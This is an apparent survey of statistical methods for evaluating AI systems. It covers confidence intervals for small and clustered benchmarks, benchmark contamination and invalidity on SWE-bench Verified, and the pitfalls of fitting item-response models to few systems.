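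*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The variance p(1 − p) in the formula then includes both the differences in difficulty between questions and the randomness in each answer. An evaluator who wants only the average therefore doesn't need the parameters for each question, such as difficulty, that an item-response model requires.

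Miller advises against trying to reduce the error by lowering an AI system's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the randomness in individual answers but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

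When two AI systems attempt the same questions, the evaluator should take the difference in their scores on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. If the two systems' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) For two systems scoring near 0.7 on 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference then falls from 1.4 points to 1.0 without adding any questions.

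### The dispute over the central limit theorem

The usual 95% interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of a single score. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

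They tested it on simulated evaluations, drawing 100 true success rates evenly from between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment five times. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setting gives much lower figures for smaller tests, about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three.

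The failure is clearest when an AI system answers all 20 questions in a test correctly. The estimated rate is 1, so the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a system with a true rate of 90% would get all 20 right in 12% of tests. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, although the true rate cannot exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score on independent questions. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate θ that satisfies

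|s − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

where s is the observed score. The ordinary interval calculates the standard error from s, so the error vanishes when s is 1. The Wilson interval calculates it separately for each candidate rate. Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives

(s + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √(4ns(1 − s) + z²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other replacement takes the middle 95% of the posterior under a uniform prior.

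| Interval | 20 of 20 correct | 19 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% to 100% | 85% to 105% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% | 76% to 99% |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 84% to 99.9% | 76% to 99% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older exact method, is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but Bowyer and colleagues found it wider than necessary.

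The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the ordinary interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but decline to name a number at which it becomes safe. No single number would work, because the interval's accuracy also depends on the score. On HumanEval's 164 questions, a score of 70% gives nearly the same interval by the ordinary formula (63% to 77%) as by Wilson's (63% to 76%). If the system gets 161 right, the ordinary interval runs from 96% to an impossible 100.2%, while Wilson's is 95% to 99%.

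The count of the rarer outcome, here three failures, is a better guide to whether the ordinary interval is reliable than the number of questions. The ordinary interval can therefore fail even on a large safety test. If an AI system gives no harmful answer to 2,000 prompts, the ordinary interval for its rate of harmful answers again has zero width, while Wilson's extends to 0.19%. Wilson's interval takes no extra effort and performs no worse on large benchmarks, so there is little reason to keep the ordinary one for a single success rate.

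### Which methods stay calibrated in small samples

The simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cover tests with 15 to 100 questions and support using Wilson's interval for a single success rate. The paper comes with evalstats, a software package that picks a method based on the type of score and the number of questions.

The bootstrap did badly in these simulations. Its coverage was only 69% with 15 results because seven of the 12 simulated success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. A system with a true rate of 98%, for example, answers all 15 questions correctly in 74% of tests. The bootstrap interval then has zero width, as it did for the 40 clean scenarios, and misses the true rate. At that rate, the interval can therefore contain the true rate at most 26% of the time.

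To check these results on real data, evalstats' developer drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark average as the true score. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case. When comparing two AI systems on the same yes-or-no questions, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage, even with 100 questions.

The Bonett–Price interval is the recommended method for those comparisons. It adds two imaginary questions, one that only the first system gets right and one that only the second does, then applies nearly the usual formula. Suppose system A answers four questions that B misses, B answers none that A misses, and they have the same result on the other 16. The ordinary paired interval for A's lead is 2 to 38 points, which suggests that A is better, while the Bonett–Price interval is −2 to 39, which includes zero. The wider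 interval is more sensible here because when two equally good systems disagree on four questions, one of them gets all four right an eighth of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method for paired comparisons, but in the evalstats simulations, Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. The ranking could depend on the kind of test, because the evalstats scenarios include very lopsided comparisons, whereas Bowyer and colleagues drew both success rates uniformly between 0 and 1.

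The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, because Wilson's interval works with fewer but is rarely very useful. With seven successes in ten, it runs from 40% to 89%.

### Questions that come in related groups

All the intervals so far assume independent questions, but even a very large benchmark may have few of them. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and an AI system that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for DROP when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. A test with about 1,040 independent questions would have the same standard error of 1.34. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 mathematics questions into several languages. Allowing for this overlap raised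 its standard error from 0.86 points to 1.62.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much average scores varied on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 results from a small AI system's attempts at the problems. The standard deviation of the average score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants from each of ten templates.

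The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases. With ten templates, it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of concentrating the questions, because drawing 100 templates from a pool of only 250 makes the 2.7-point error unusually small. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points, which suggests that concentrating the questions nearly tripled the error.

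Adding more variants of the same template hardly helps, because the correlation between them is about 0.74. Doubling their number from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by about 2%. To correct for this correlation, one can resample whole templates in a bootstrap, but the resulting intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten templates give too little information about how much templates differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from separate data and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets that drew several problems from each template. Hierarchical intervals have the same problem when there are too few groups.

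The problem is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified than on GSM-Symbolic. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and for a typical AI system, the project a task comes from explains only 3% of the variance in results. Forty tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

### A benchmark that does not match the intended use

A standard error estimates how far the observed score is likely to be from the average over more questions of the same kind, scored the same way. A larger benchmark makes the estimate of that average more precise, but this doesn't help if the average is the wrong quantity to measure.

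In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent tries to repair a fault in a software project, and automated tests check the repair. An agent that scores 60% may not be able to deal with 60% of such faults, because a repair can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs, covering 95 tasks and five AI systems. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each repair. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, some for poor code quality and others because the repair broke something else or did not fix the fault.

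Reviewers are inconsistent too. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had merged, so METR measured the AI systems against that baseline. With this adjustment, the AI systems' rate of acceptable repairs was 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, and the newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result is still a strong criticism of the benchmark score. The 24-point gap is twelve times the standard error for 500 independent tasks at a success rate of 0.7, and adding tasks with the same kind of automated tests would not change it.

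### Breaking a large benchmark into small parts

An evaluator who divides a benchmark of 2,000 questions into 100 topics has 20 questions per topic and a behavioural model with 100 parameters. If the AI system's true rate of correct answers were 70% on every topic, each topic's score would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. On average, the best topic would score about 93% and the worst about 43%. These differences would all be noise, but a chart of the scores would appear to show the system's strengths and weaknesses.

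Bowyer and colleagues give examples of how small the parts of a benchmark can be. CUAD, a benchmark on legal contracts, has 510 documents of 25 types, or about 20 per type. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a model's true success rate is 0.7, its score on three independent problems has a standard error of 26 percentage points.

They also argue that the size of a whole benchmark cannot justify using the central limit theorem, because questions from different sub-tasks do not follow the same distribution. This is right for the score on each sub-task but too strict for the overall average, because averages of independent scores approach a normal distribution even when success rates differ, as long as a few questions do not dominate. If the benchmark always has the same mix of sub-tasks, the ordinary formula for the standard error,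 if anything, slightly overstates the uncertainty.

Partial pooling reduces the noise in topic scores. An evaluator can also choose in advance the few topics that matter for the decision and write more questions for them. An evaluator who instead searches 100 topics for the weakest and reports its score repeats the mistake of circular analysis, unless new questions on that topic confirm the result.

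### AI systems fitted to the test

"Overfitting" can also mean that a developer has fitted the AI system to the test, which is a different problem from an analyst fitting a behavioural model to noise. The developer trains the system on the benchmark's questions, perhaps by accident, or tunes it until its benchmark score rises. The average score may then be precise and correct for the benchmark, but the system does worse on new questions of the same kind.

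OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a case of this. The tasks come from public software projects, so the original fixes can easily end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorised material. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

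Faults in the benchmark make such memories more useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 system had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair need not have. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

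GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter of that name. Without information about that version, a model would have had to guess the name.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. If a system that has not memorised material from these tasks in training fails nearly all of them, it can score little above 84%, so further gains near the top would depend increasingly on memorisation. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of any system's score come from exposure in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that others do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified*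 page.

Adding more questions would not correct for those the system saw in training, because that exposure shifts the average itself. Suppose an AI system can solve 60% of new tasks but 90% of those it saw in training, and it has seen half the benchmark. Its expected score is 75%. With 2,000 independent tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 77%, well above the 60% a user would see on new tasks. The system would probably have seen a similar share of another 2,000 tasks from the same public sources, so adding them would only narrow the interval around 75%. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the system is as likely to have seen the held-out questions as the rest.

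A larger benchmark reduces one of the errors that tuning causes. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an AI system and releases the one with the best score, that score is partly luck. With 500 questions, a true success rate of 0.7 and independent errors, the score would be about 4 percentage points too high on average. With 5,000 questions, it would be only about 1 point too high. Both figures are lower if all the versions attempt the same questions. But if the developer has tuned the system to the benchmark's format or its most common types of problem, the system really is better at that benchmark, and making the benchmark larger doesn't shrink this advantage.

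To detect exposure or tuning, the evaluator needs questions that could not have influenced the AI system, such as ones written after its training ended or ones kept private. A few hundred can be enough. If the system in the example attempted 200 new tasks, its expected score would be 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and the 15-point drop from its benchmark score would be hard to attribute to chance. The new tasks must be as difficult as the old ones, or the evaluator could mistake the effect of harder questions for memorisation.

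## Question-level models fitted to few AI systems

An average score gives every question the same weight, and it can fairly compare only AI systems that attempted the same questions. An item-response model estimates each question's difficulty as well as each system's ability, so an evaluator can use it to compare systems that attempted different questions, or to predict how a system would do on questions it never attempted. But the evaluator often has to estimate all the difficulties from the results of only a couple of dozen systems.

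### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest item-response model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

Here p is the chance that the system answers correctly, θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and one whose ability is one unit above it does so 73% of the time.

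The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong systems from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, a system whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a system one unit below does so 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.2, those rates are 55% and 45%, so a system's result on the question is weak evidence of its ability.

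The scale for ability and difficulty has no natural zero or unit. As Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the likelihood unchanged, and adjusting the discriminations can offset any stretching of the scale. Evaluators usually set the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation of abilities to 1.

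Suppose 15 AI systems attempt 1,000 questions once each. The Rasch model has 1,015 parameters and the two-parameter model has 2,015, minus one or two fixed to set the scale. Each system's ability is estimated from 1,000 answers, but each question's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from only 15, even though the larger model has more than seven results per parameter overall. Adding 1,000 questions would add 15,000 results but also 2,000 parameters to the larger model, and each new question's difficulty and discrimination would again be estimated from 15 answers.

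The table shows how little 15 answers can determine. It gives approximate standard errors for a question of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1, assuming that abilities are normally distributed and the evaluator already knows them exactly.

| AI systems | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
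| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 15 systems, an evaluator could hardly tell a question with a discrimination of 1 from one that doesn't separate systems at all. Adding questions wouldn't solve this, because it would make the ability estimates more precise, and the table is already calculated as if abilities were known exactly.

### More systems, repeated runs and shared structure

In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) simulated tests with 25 to 1,000 AI systems and 100 questions. The errors in the question parameters fell with the square root of the number of systems. In a second set of simulations, the errors in the abilities fell with the square root of the number of questions.

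Extra systems help less if they are near-copies of one another. A base system and five fine-tuned versions of it may fail the same questions for the same reasons, so they provide less information than six unrelated systems would. Land and Bikel therefore chose 114 systems whose answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8. Even thousands of systems can't make a poor question informative. When Takayama and Shimizu fitted a model to leaderboard results from more than 6,500 entries, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of zero.

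Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of how often each of the 15 systems solves a question, but they add no new systems to the ability scale. If one strong system always fails a question because of a quirk in its training, ten runs will produce ten failures, and the fitted model will attribute the quirk's effect to the question.

The probability a system assigns to the correct option carries more information than whether its answer was right. Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 simulated systems that didn't report this probability. Adding 50 that did reduced the errors in the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 that didn't. This result depended on the probabilities having the same average as the right-or-wrong results, which was not the case in real leaderboard data. Many commercial systems also don't provide these probabilities.

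Shared structure reduces the number of parameters without adding data. The Rasch model uses one discrimination for all questions, METR's curve derives difficulty from human time, and priors pull unusual estimates towards typical ones. Land and Bikel needed such structure because their full model has four parameters per question, including a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling on success, which makes roughly 80,000 parameters for about 20,000 questions. They first fitted a simpler model to 16,300 of the questions, with one discrimination for each subset of a benchmark and a fixed floor and ceiling. They then held the resulting ability estimates constant while fitting each question separately.

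This makes the ability estimates more trustworthy, but the final parameters of each question are still estimated from at most 114 answers. Of the 19,164 estimated ceilings, 12,357 were above 0.999 and 151 were below 0.001, so for most questions the estimate was at the edge of its range. Shared structure also can't show how a question differs from the rest. For example, a model that assumes all questions have the same discrimination can't identify one that fails to separate systems.

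### The Neyman–Scott problem

Estimates of a system's ability use far more answers than estimates of a question's parameters, but they can still be wrong. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that maximum likelihood can converge to a wrong value, however much data there is, if each new batch of data brings its own parameter, as each new question does in an item-response model.

Suppose systems A and B attempt every question once, and the evaluator fits the Rasch model by maximum likelihood to estimate the gap between their abilities, δ = θ_A − θ_B. A alone solves 120 questions and B alone solves 60. Questions that both solve or both fail don't affect the estimate, because their fitted difficulties are infinitely low or infinitely high, which makes both systems' results on them certain whatever the gap.

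Joint maximum likelihood estimates the abilities and difficulties together. Take a question that only one system solved. The best-fitting difficulty makes the expected number of successes equal to the observed number, which is one, so the two systems' chances must add up to 1. This happens when the difficulty is exactly halfway between the two abilities. A's log-odds of success are then δ/2 and B's are −δ/2. If A's chance is p, B's is 1 − p, and the likelihoods are:

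- A alone solves the question: p × p = p²
- B alone solves the question: (1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)²

The likelihood over all 180 questions is p²⁴⁰ × (1 − p)¹²⁰, which is highest at p = 2/3. The log-odds of 2/3 are ln 2, so δ/2 = ln 2 and the estimated gap is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

Conditional maximum likelihood avoids estimating the difficulties. It asks only how probable it is that A was the one who succeeded, given that exactly one of them did. Under the Rasch model, A's odds of success on a question are e^(θ_A − b) and B's are e^(θ_B − b), so this probability is

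e^(θ_A − b) / (e^(θ_A − b) + e^(θ_B − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ))

The difficulty b cancels. A was the one that succeeded on 120 of the 180 questions, so 1/(1 + e^(−δ)) = 2/3, which gives δ = ln 2, or about 0.69. This estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true gap as the number of questions grows.

If A alone solves n₁ questions and B alone solves n₂, the joint method estimates the gap between them as 2 ln(n₁/n₂), which is always twice the conditional estimate of ln(n₁/n₂). If the benchmark were ten times as large and the counts were 1,200 and 600, the joint estimate would still be 2 ln 2. The standard error of the conditional estimate would fall from 0.16 to 0.05, and that of the joint estimate would shrink in the same proportion, but the joint estimate would still be centred on twice the true gap. On a question that B solves half the time, the joint estimate would put A's chance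 of success at 80% when it is really 67%.

The joint method goes wrong because it estimates each question's difficulty from the same two answers that it uses to compare the systems. Once the difficulty is at the midpoint, the method counts A's success and B's failure as two separate pieces of evidence that A is stronger, so p appears squared and the 180 questions count as 360 observations.

More answers per question reduce the error. The joint estimate is about 1.34 times the true gap on a large benchmark if both systems attempt every question twice, the true gap is ln 2, and all questions are midway between the systems in difficulty. A common rule of thumb for the Rasch model is that joint estimation inflates the gaps by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question. By that rule, 15 systems with one run each would inflate the gaps by about 7%, which is much less serious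 than doubling them.

The two-parameter model has no equally simple fix. The same calculation gives 1/(1 + e^(−aδ)), which no longer contains the question's difficulty but still depends on its unknown discrimination, a. The usual alternative is to average the likelihood over a distribution for the parameters whose number grows with the data. In educational testing, thousands of people take a short test, so statisticians average over people's abilities. With few AI systems and many questions, the evaluator should average over the question parameters instead.

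### A fit to 15 AI systems

The instruction-following benchmark in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) shows how the two-parameter model behaves with so few AI systems. Vasileva gave 15 systems prompts with up to 12 simultaneous constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and counted a run as a success only if the answer met all of them. She removed 1,131 prompts that every system passed or every system failed, then fitted both item-response models to the remaining 2,952.

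The Rasch fit converged and ranked the systems in the same order as their raw success rates. Vasileva takes this as confirmation that differences in difficulty had not distorted the raw scores. But when all systems attempt the same questions, the Rasch model always produces this agreement, however the difficulties are distributed. It estimates a system's ability as the value at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number, so a system that solves more questions always gets a higher estimate.

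The two-parameter fit had about 5,900 parameters for some 44,000 results. Vasileva had added a penalty that pulled the discriminations towards 1, but the fit still failed to converge after 333 iterations and two million function evaluations. The estimated abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. On the Rasch scale, abilities ran from −2.9 to 4.3.

The penalty controlled the discriminations, which averaged 0.67 and never exceeded 1.70. The abilities and difficulties had no such penalty, so the software improved the fit by pushing them further apart. The result resembles the infinite slopes caused by separation, because the predictions depend only on the product a × (θ − b), which can become extreme even if a stays moderate.

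The two-parameter fit still had the higher likelihood, as expected from a model with nearly 3,000 extra parameters. An evaluator comparing the two fits by likelihood alone would have chosen the one whose ability estimates were meaningless.

Its ranking of the systems was still close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.986. Four swaps between neighbouring systems would produce that figure. Rank correlation is a poor test of such a fit, because a fit can fail to reproduce the original parameters and still rank 15 very different systems in nearly the same order.

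### Priors with 24 AI systems

Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted the two-parameter model to results from 24 AI systems on ProofGrid, their benchmark of formal proofs. One task has 400 questions, so the model has 824 parameters to estimate from 9,600 results. They warn that discrimination estimates are especially fragile in this situation, and that fitting without priors risks separation and overfitting.

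They therefore gave every parameter a normal prior. They put the prior for each discrimination on its logarithm, which also keeps the discrimination positive. The software alternates between adjusting each question's difficulty and discrimination with the abilities held constant, and adjusting each ability with the question parameters held constant. After every round it rescales the abilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it keeps the discriminations within fixed limits throughout.

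These priors cover all three kinds of parameter, whereas Vasileva's penalty covered only the discriminations, so the software can't lower the penalty on one kind by inflating another. The fits converged to moderate values, with abilities from −1.8 to 2.1 on a task where the systems fill in hidden parts of a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that the priors make the estimates more stable but don't remove the underlying shortage of systems.

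The shortage of systems is visible in a harder proof-writing task, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ability of 3.3 and the next system, GPT-5.2, had 1.6. More than 60 questions fell in one narrow band of difficulty between the two, probably because only Gemini solved them. A question's estimates depend only on which systems solved it, so the fit can't distinguish questions with identical results. If only Gemini solved them, this is a case of separation, and the prior largely determines where these questions fall between the two abilities and how steep their curves are.

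These estimates can be used to sort questions roughly into easy, middling and hard for the 24 systems, but they are weak evidence that one particular question separates systems better than another. A careful evaluator would refit the model, leaving out one system at a time, and check how much each question's estimates change.

### A comparison with about 100 systems

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about four times as many systems. They ran 102 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, and 103 on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. All were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. For each language, and for each subject area of MMLU, they fitted the Rasch model, the two-parameter model and a three-parameter model that adds a floor for guessing.

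They used each fit to select the half of the questions most informative about an average system, then checked whether accuracy on that half ranked the systems in the same order as accuracy on all the questions. The table gives the median rank correlation for the 20% of systems they kept out of the fitting.

| Fit used to choose questions | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Two parameters | 0.953 | 0.831 |
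| Three parameters | 0.951 | 0.691 |

The richer models fitted most data sets better but selected worse subsets of questions. The choice of model mattered more on MMLU than on MGSM, perhaps because the MMLU subsets had about 33 questions and the MGSM subsets had 125. The Rasch model's 1.000 on MMLU is suspiciously high, since some systems would normally rank differently on 33 questions than on the full 66. Its advantage on MMLU may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

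Noise in the estimates is probably not the whole explanation. When Dhar and colleagues split the systems into two groups and fitted each separately, the two fits gave similar question parameters within a language. Across languages, the difficulties of MGSM's questions were moderately consistent, but their discriminations hardly agreed. A two-parameter fit can be stable with this number of systems, but a question that separates systems well in one version of a benchmark may not do so in another.

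### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Once an evaluator has reliable question parameters, a new AI system needs far fewer runs. The method has four steps:

1. Fit an item-response model to earlier systems' results on the whole benchmark.
2. Hold the difficulties and discriminations fixed, and run the new system on a few questions.
3. Find the ability that makes those results most probable. This is now the only parameter to estimate.
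4. Use that ability to predict the chance of success on every question the system did not attempt, and average these chances with the observed results.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions of difficulty −1 and 500 of difficulty 1, all with a discrimination of 1. The new system solves 10 of 20 hard questions, so its estimated ability is 1. It should then solve about 50% of the remaining hard questions and 88% of the easy ones, for a predicted score of 69% on the whole benchmark. The raw score of 50% would have been far too low because the evaluator ran only hard questions.

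The standard error of this prediction is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the plain average score on 20 randomly chosen questions. The gain is small because the questions all have moderate discrimination. The 8-point figure includes only the random variation in the new system's 20 answers and treats the question difficulties as known.

A question's information about ability is a² × p × (1 − p), so the most useful questions have high discriminations and difficulties close to the system's ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use this to choose questions one at a time. They fitted the two-parameter model to 102 systems for each of six benchmarks. After each answer, their method, Fluid Benchmarking, updates its estimate of the new system's ability and selects the question with the most information at that level. It stops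 after a fixed number of questions and reports the ability estimate, leaving out the fourth step.

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on successive versions of six other systems, saved during training. To check whether the estimated abilities carried over to other benchmarks, they used them to predict a system's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an existing method that also used ten. With 143 questions, the advantage almost disappeared, with average errors of 8.6 places for their method and 8.7 for another existing method. They also tried models with several abilities per system, but these did worse than models with a single ability per benchmark.

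Choosing questions by their estimated discrimination makes them look more informative than they are when the estimates come from few systems. Suppose all 1,000 questions have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.26, as they would with 100 systems. The 50 highest estimates will average about 1.5. An evaluator who picks those 50 questions will overestimate their information by a factor of more than two, and will report too narrow an interval for the new system's ability. With 15 systems the error would be far worse. The same selection effect makes the best of many benchmark scores too high.

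### Whether the method works for stronger systems

Evaluators most want such predictions for new systems that are better than all earlier ones. The tests above do not isolate that case. Dhar and colleagues' held-out systems came from the same pool of small open systems as the ones they fitted, and Hofmann and colleagues' test versions started from near-random performance early in training. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which selects questions with a three-parameter model, checks the abilities estimated from its short tests against those estimated from the whole question bank. Both sets of estimates use the same question parameters, so they could agree even if those parameters were wrong for a stronger system.

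Errors are likely to be larger for stronger systems, because the questions that matter most for them are ones that earlier systems nearly always failed. If 100 systems have abilities with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about one will solve a question of difficulty 5, and in about a third of cases none will. Many fits drop questions that no system solved, because the maximum likelihood estimate of their difficulty is not finite. A prior would give a finite estimate, but the earlier results only show that the difficulty is high.

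A stronger system may also have different strengths from its predecessors. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of this among existing systems on questions about government and politics. Systems derived from Mistral's models formed a separate group, in which estimated ability had a different relation to the average probability given to correct answers. If a new family of systems differs in the same way, the ability estimated from a few questions will give a biased prediction of the full score.

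Wrong answer keys are also a problem, because a better system is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. Land and Bikel looked for questions on which the reference answer became less likely as ability rose. Of 19,164 questions, they found 874 whose results fitted a ceiling of zero better than a ceiling of one. About 81% of these 874 had a wrong or debatable reference answer, according to a check by GPT-5.4. The two-parameter model with positive discriminations always predicts that success rises with ability, so it would predict the wrong trend on such questions.

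An evaluator can test the method on existing results by estimating the question parameters only from systems released before some date, then predicting the scores of later systems that scored higher on the full set of questions. Comparing these predictions with a plain average over the same number of random questions would show whether the item-response model still helps. The evaluator should check both the size and the direction of the errors, since a method that underestimates every stronger system would hide the progress it is meant to measure. For a new system, the evaluator can also add a random sample of the questions that all earlier systems failed and score it as a simple average, which needs no difficulty estimates.
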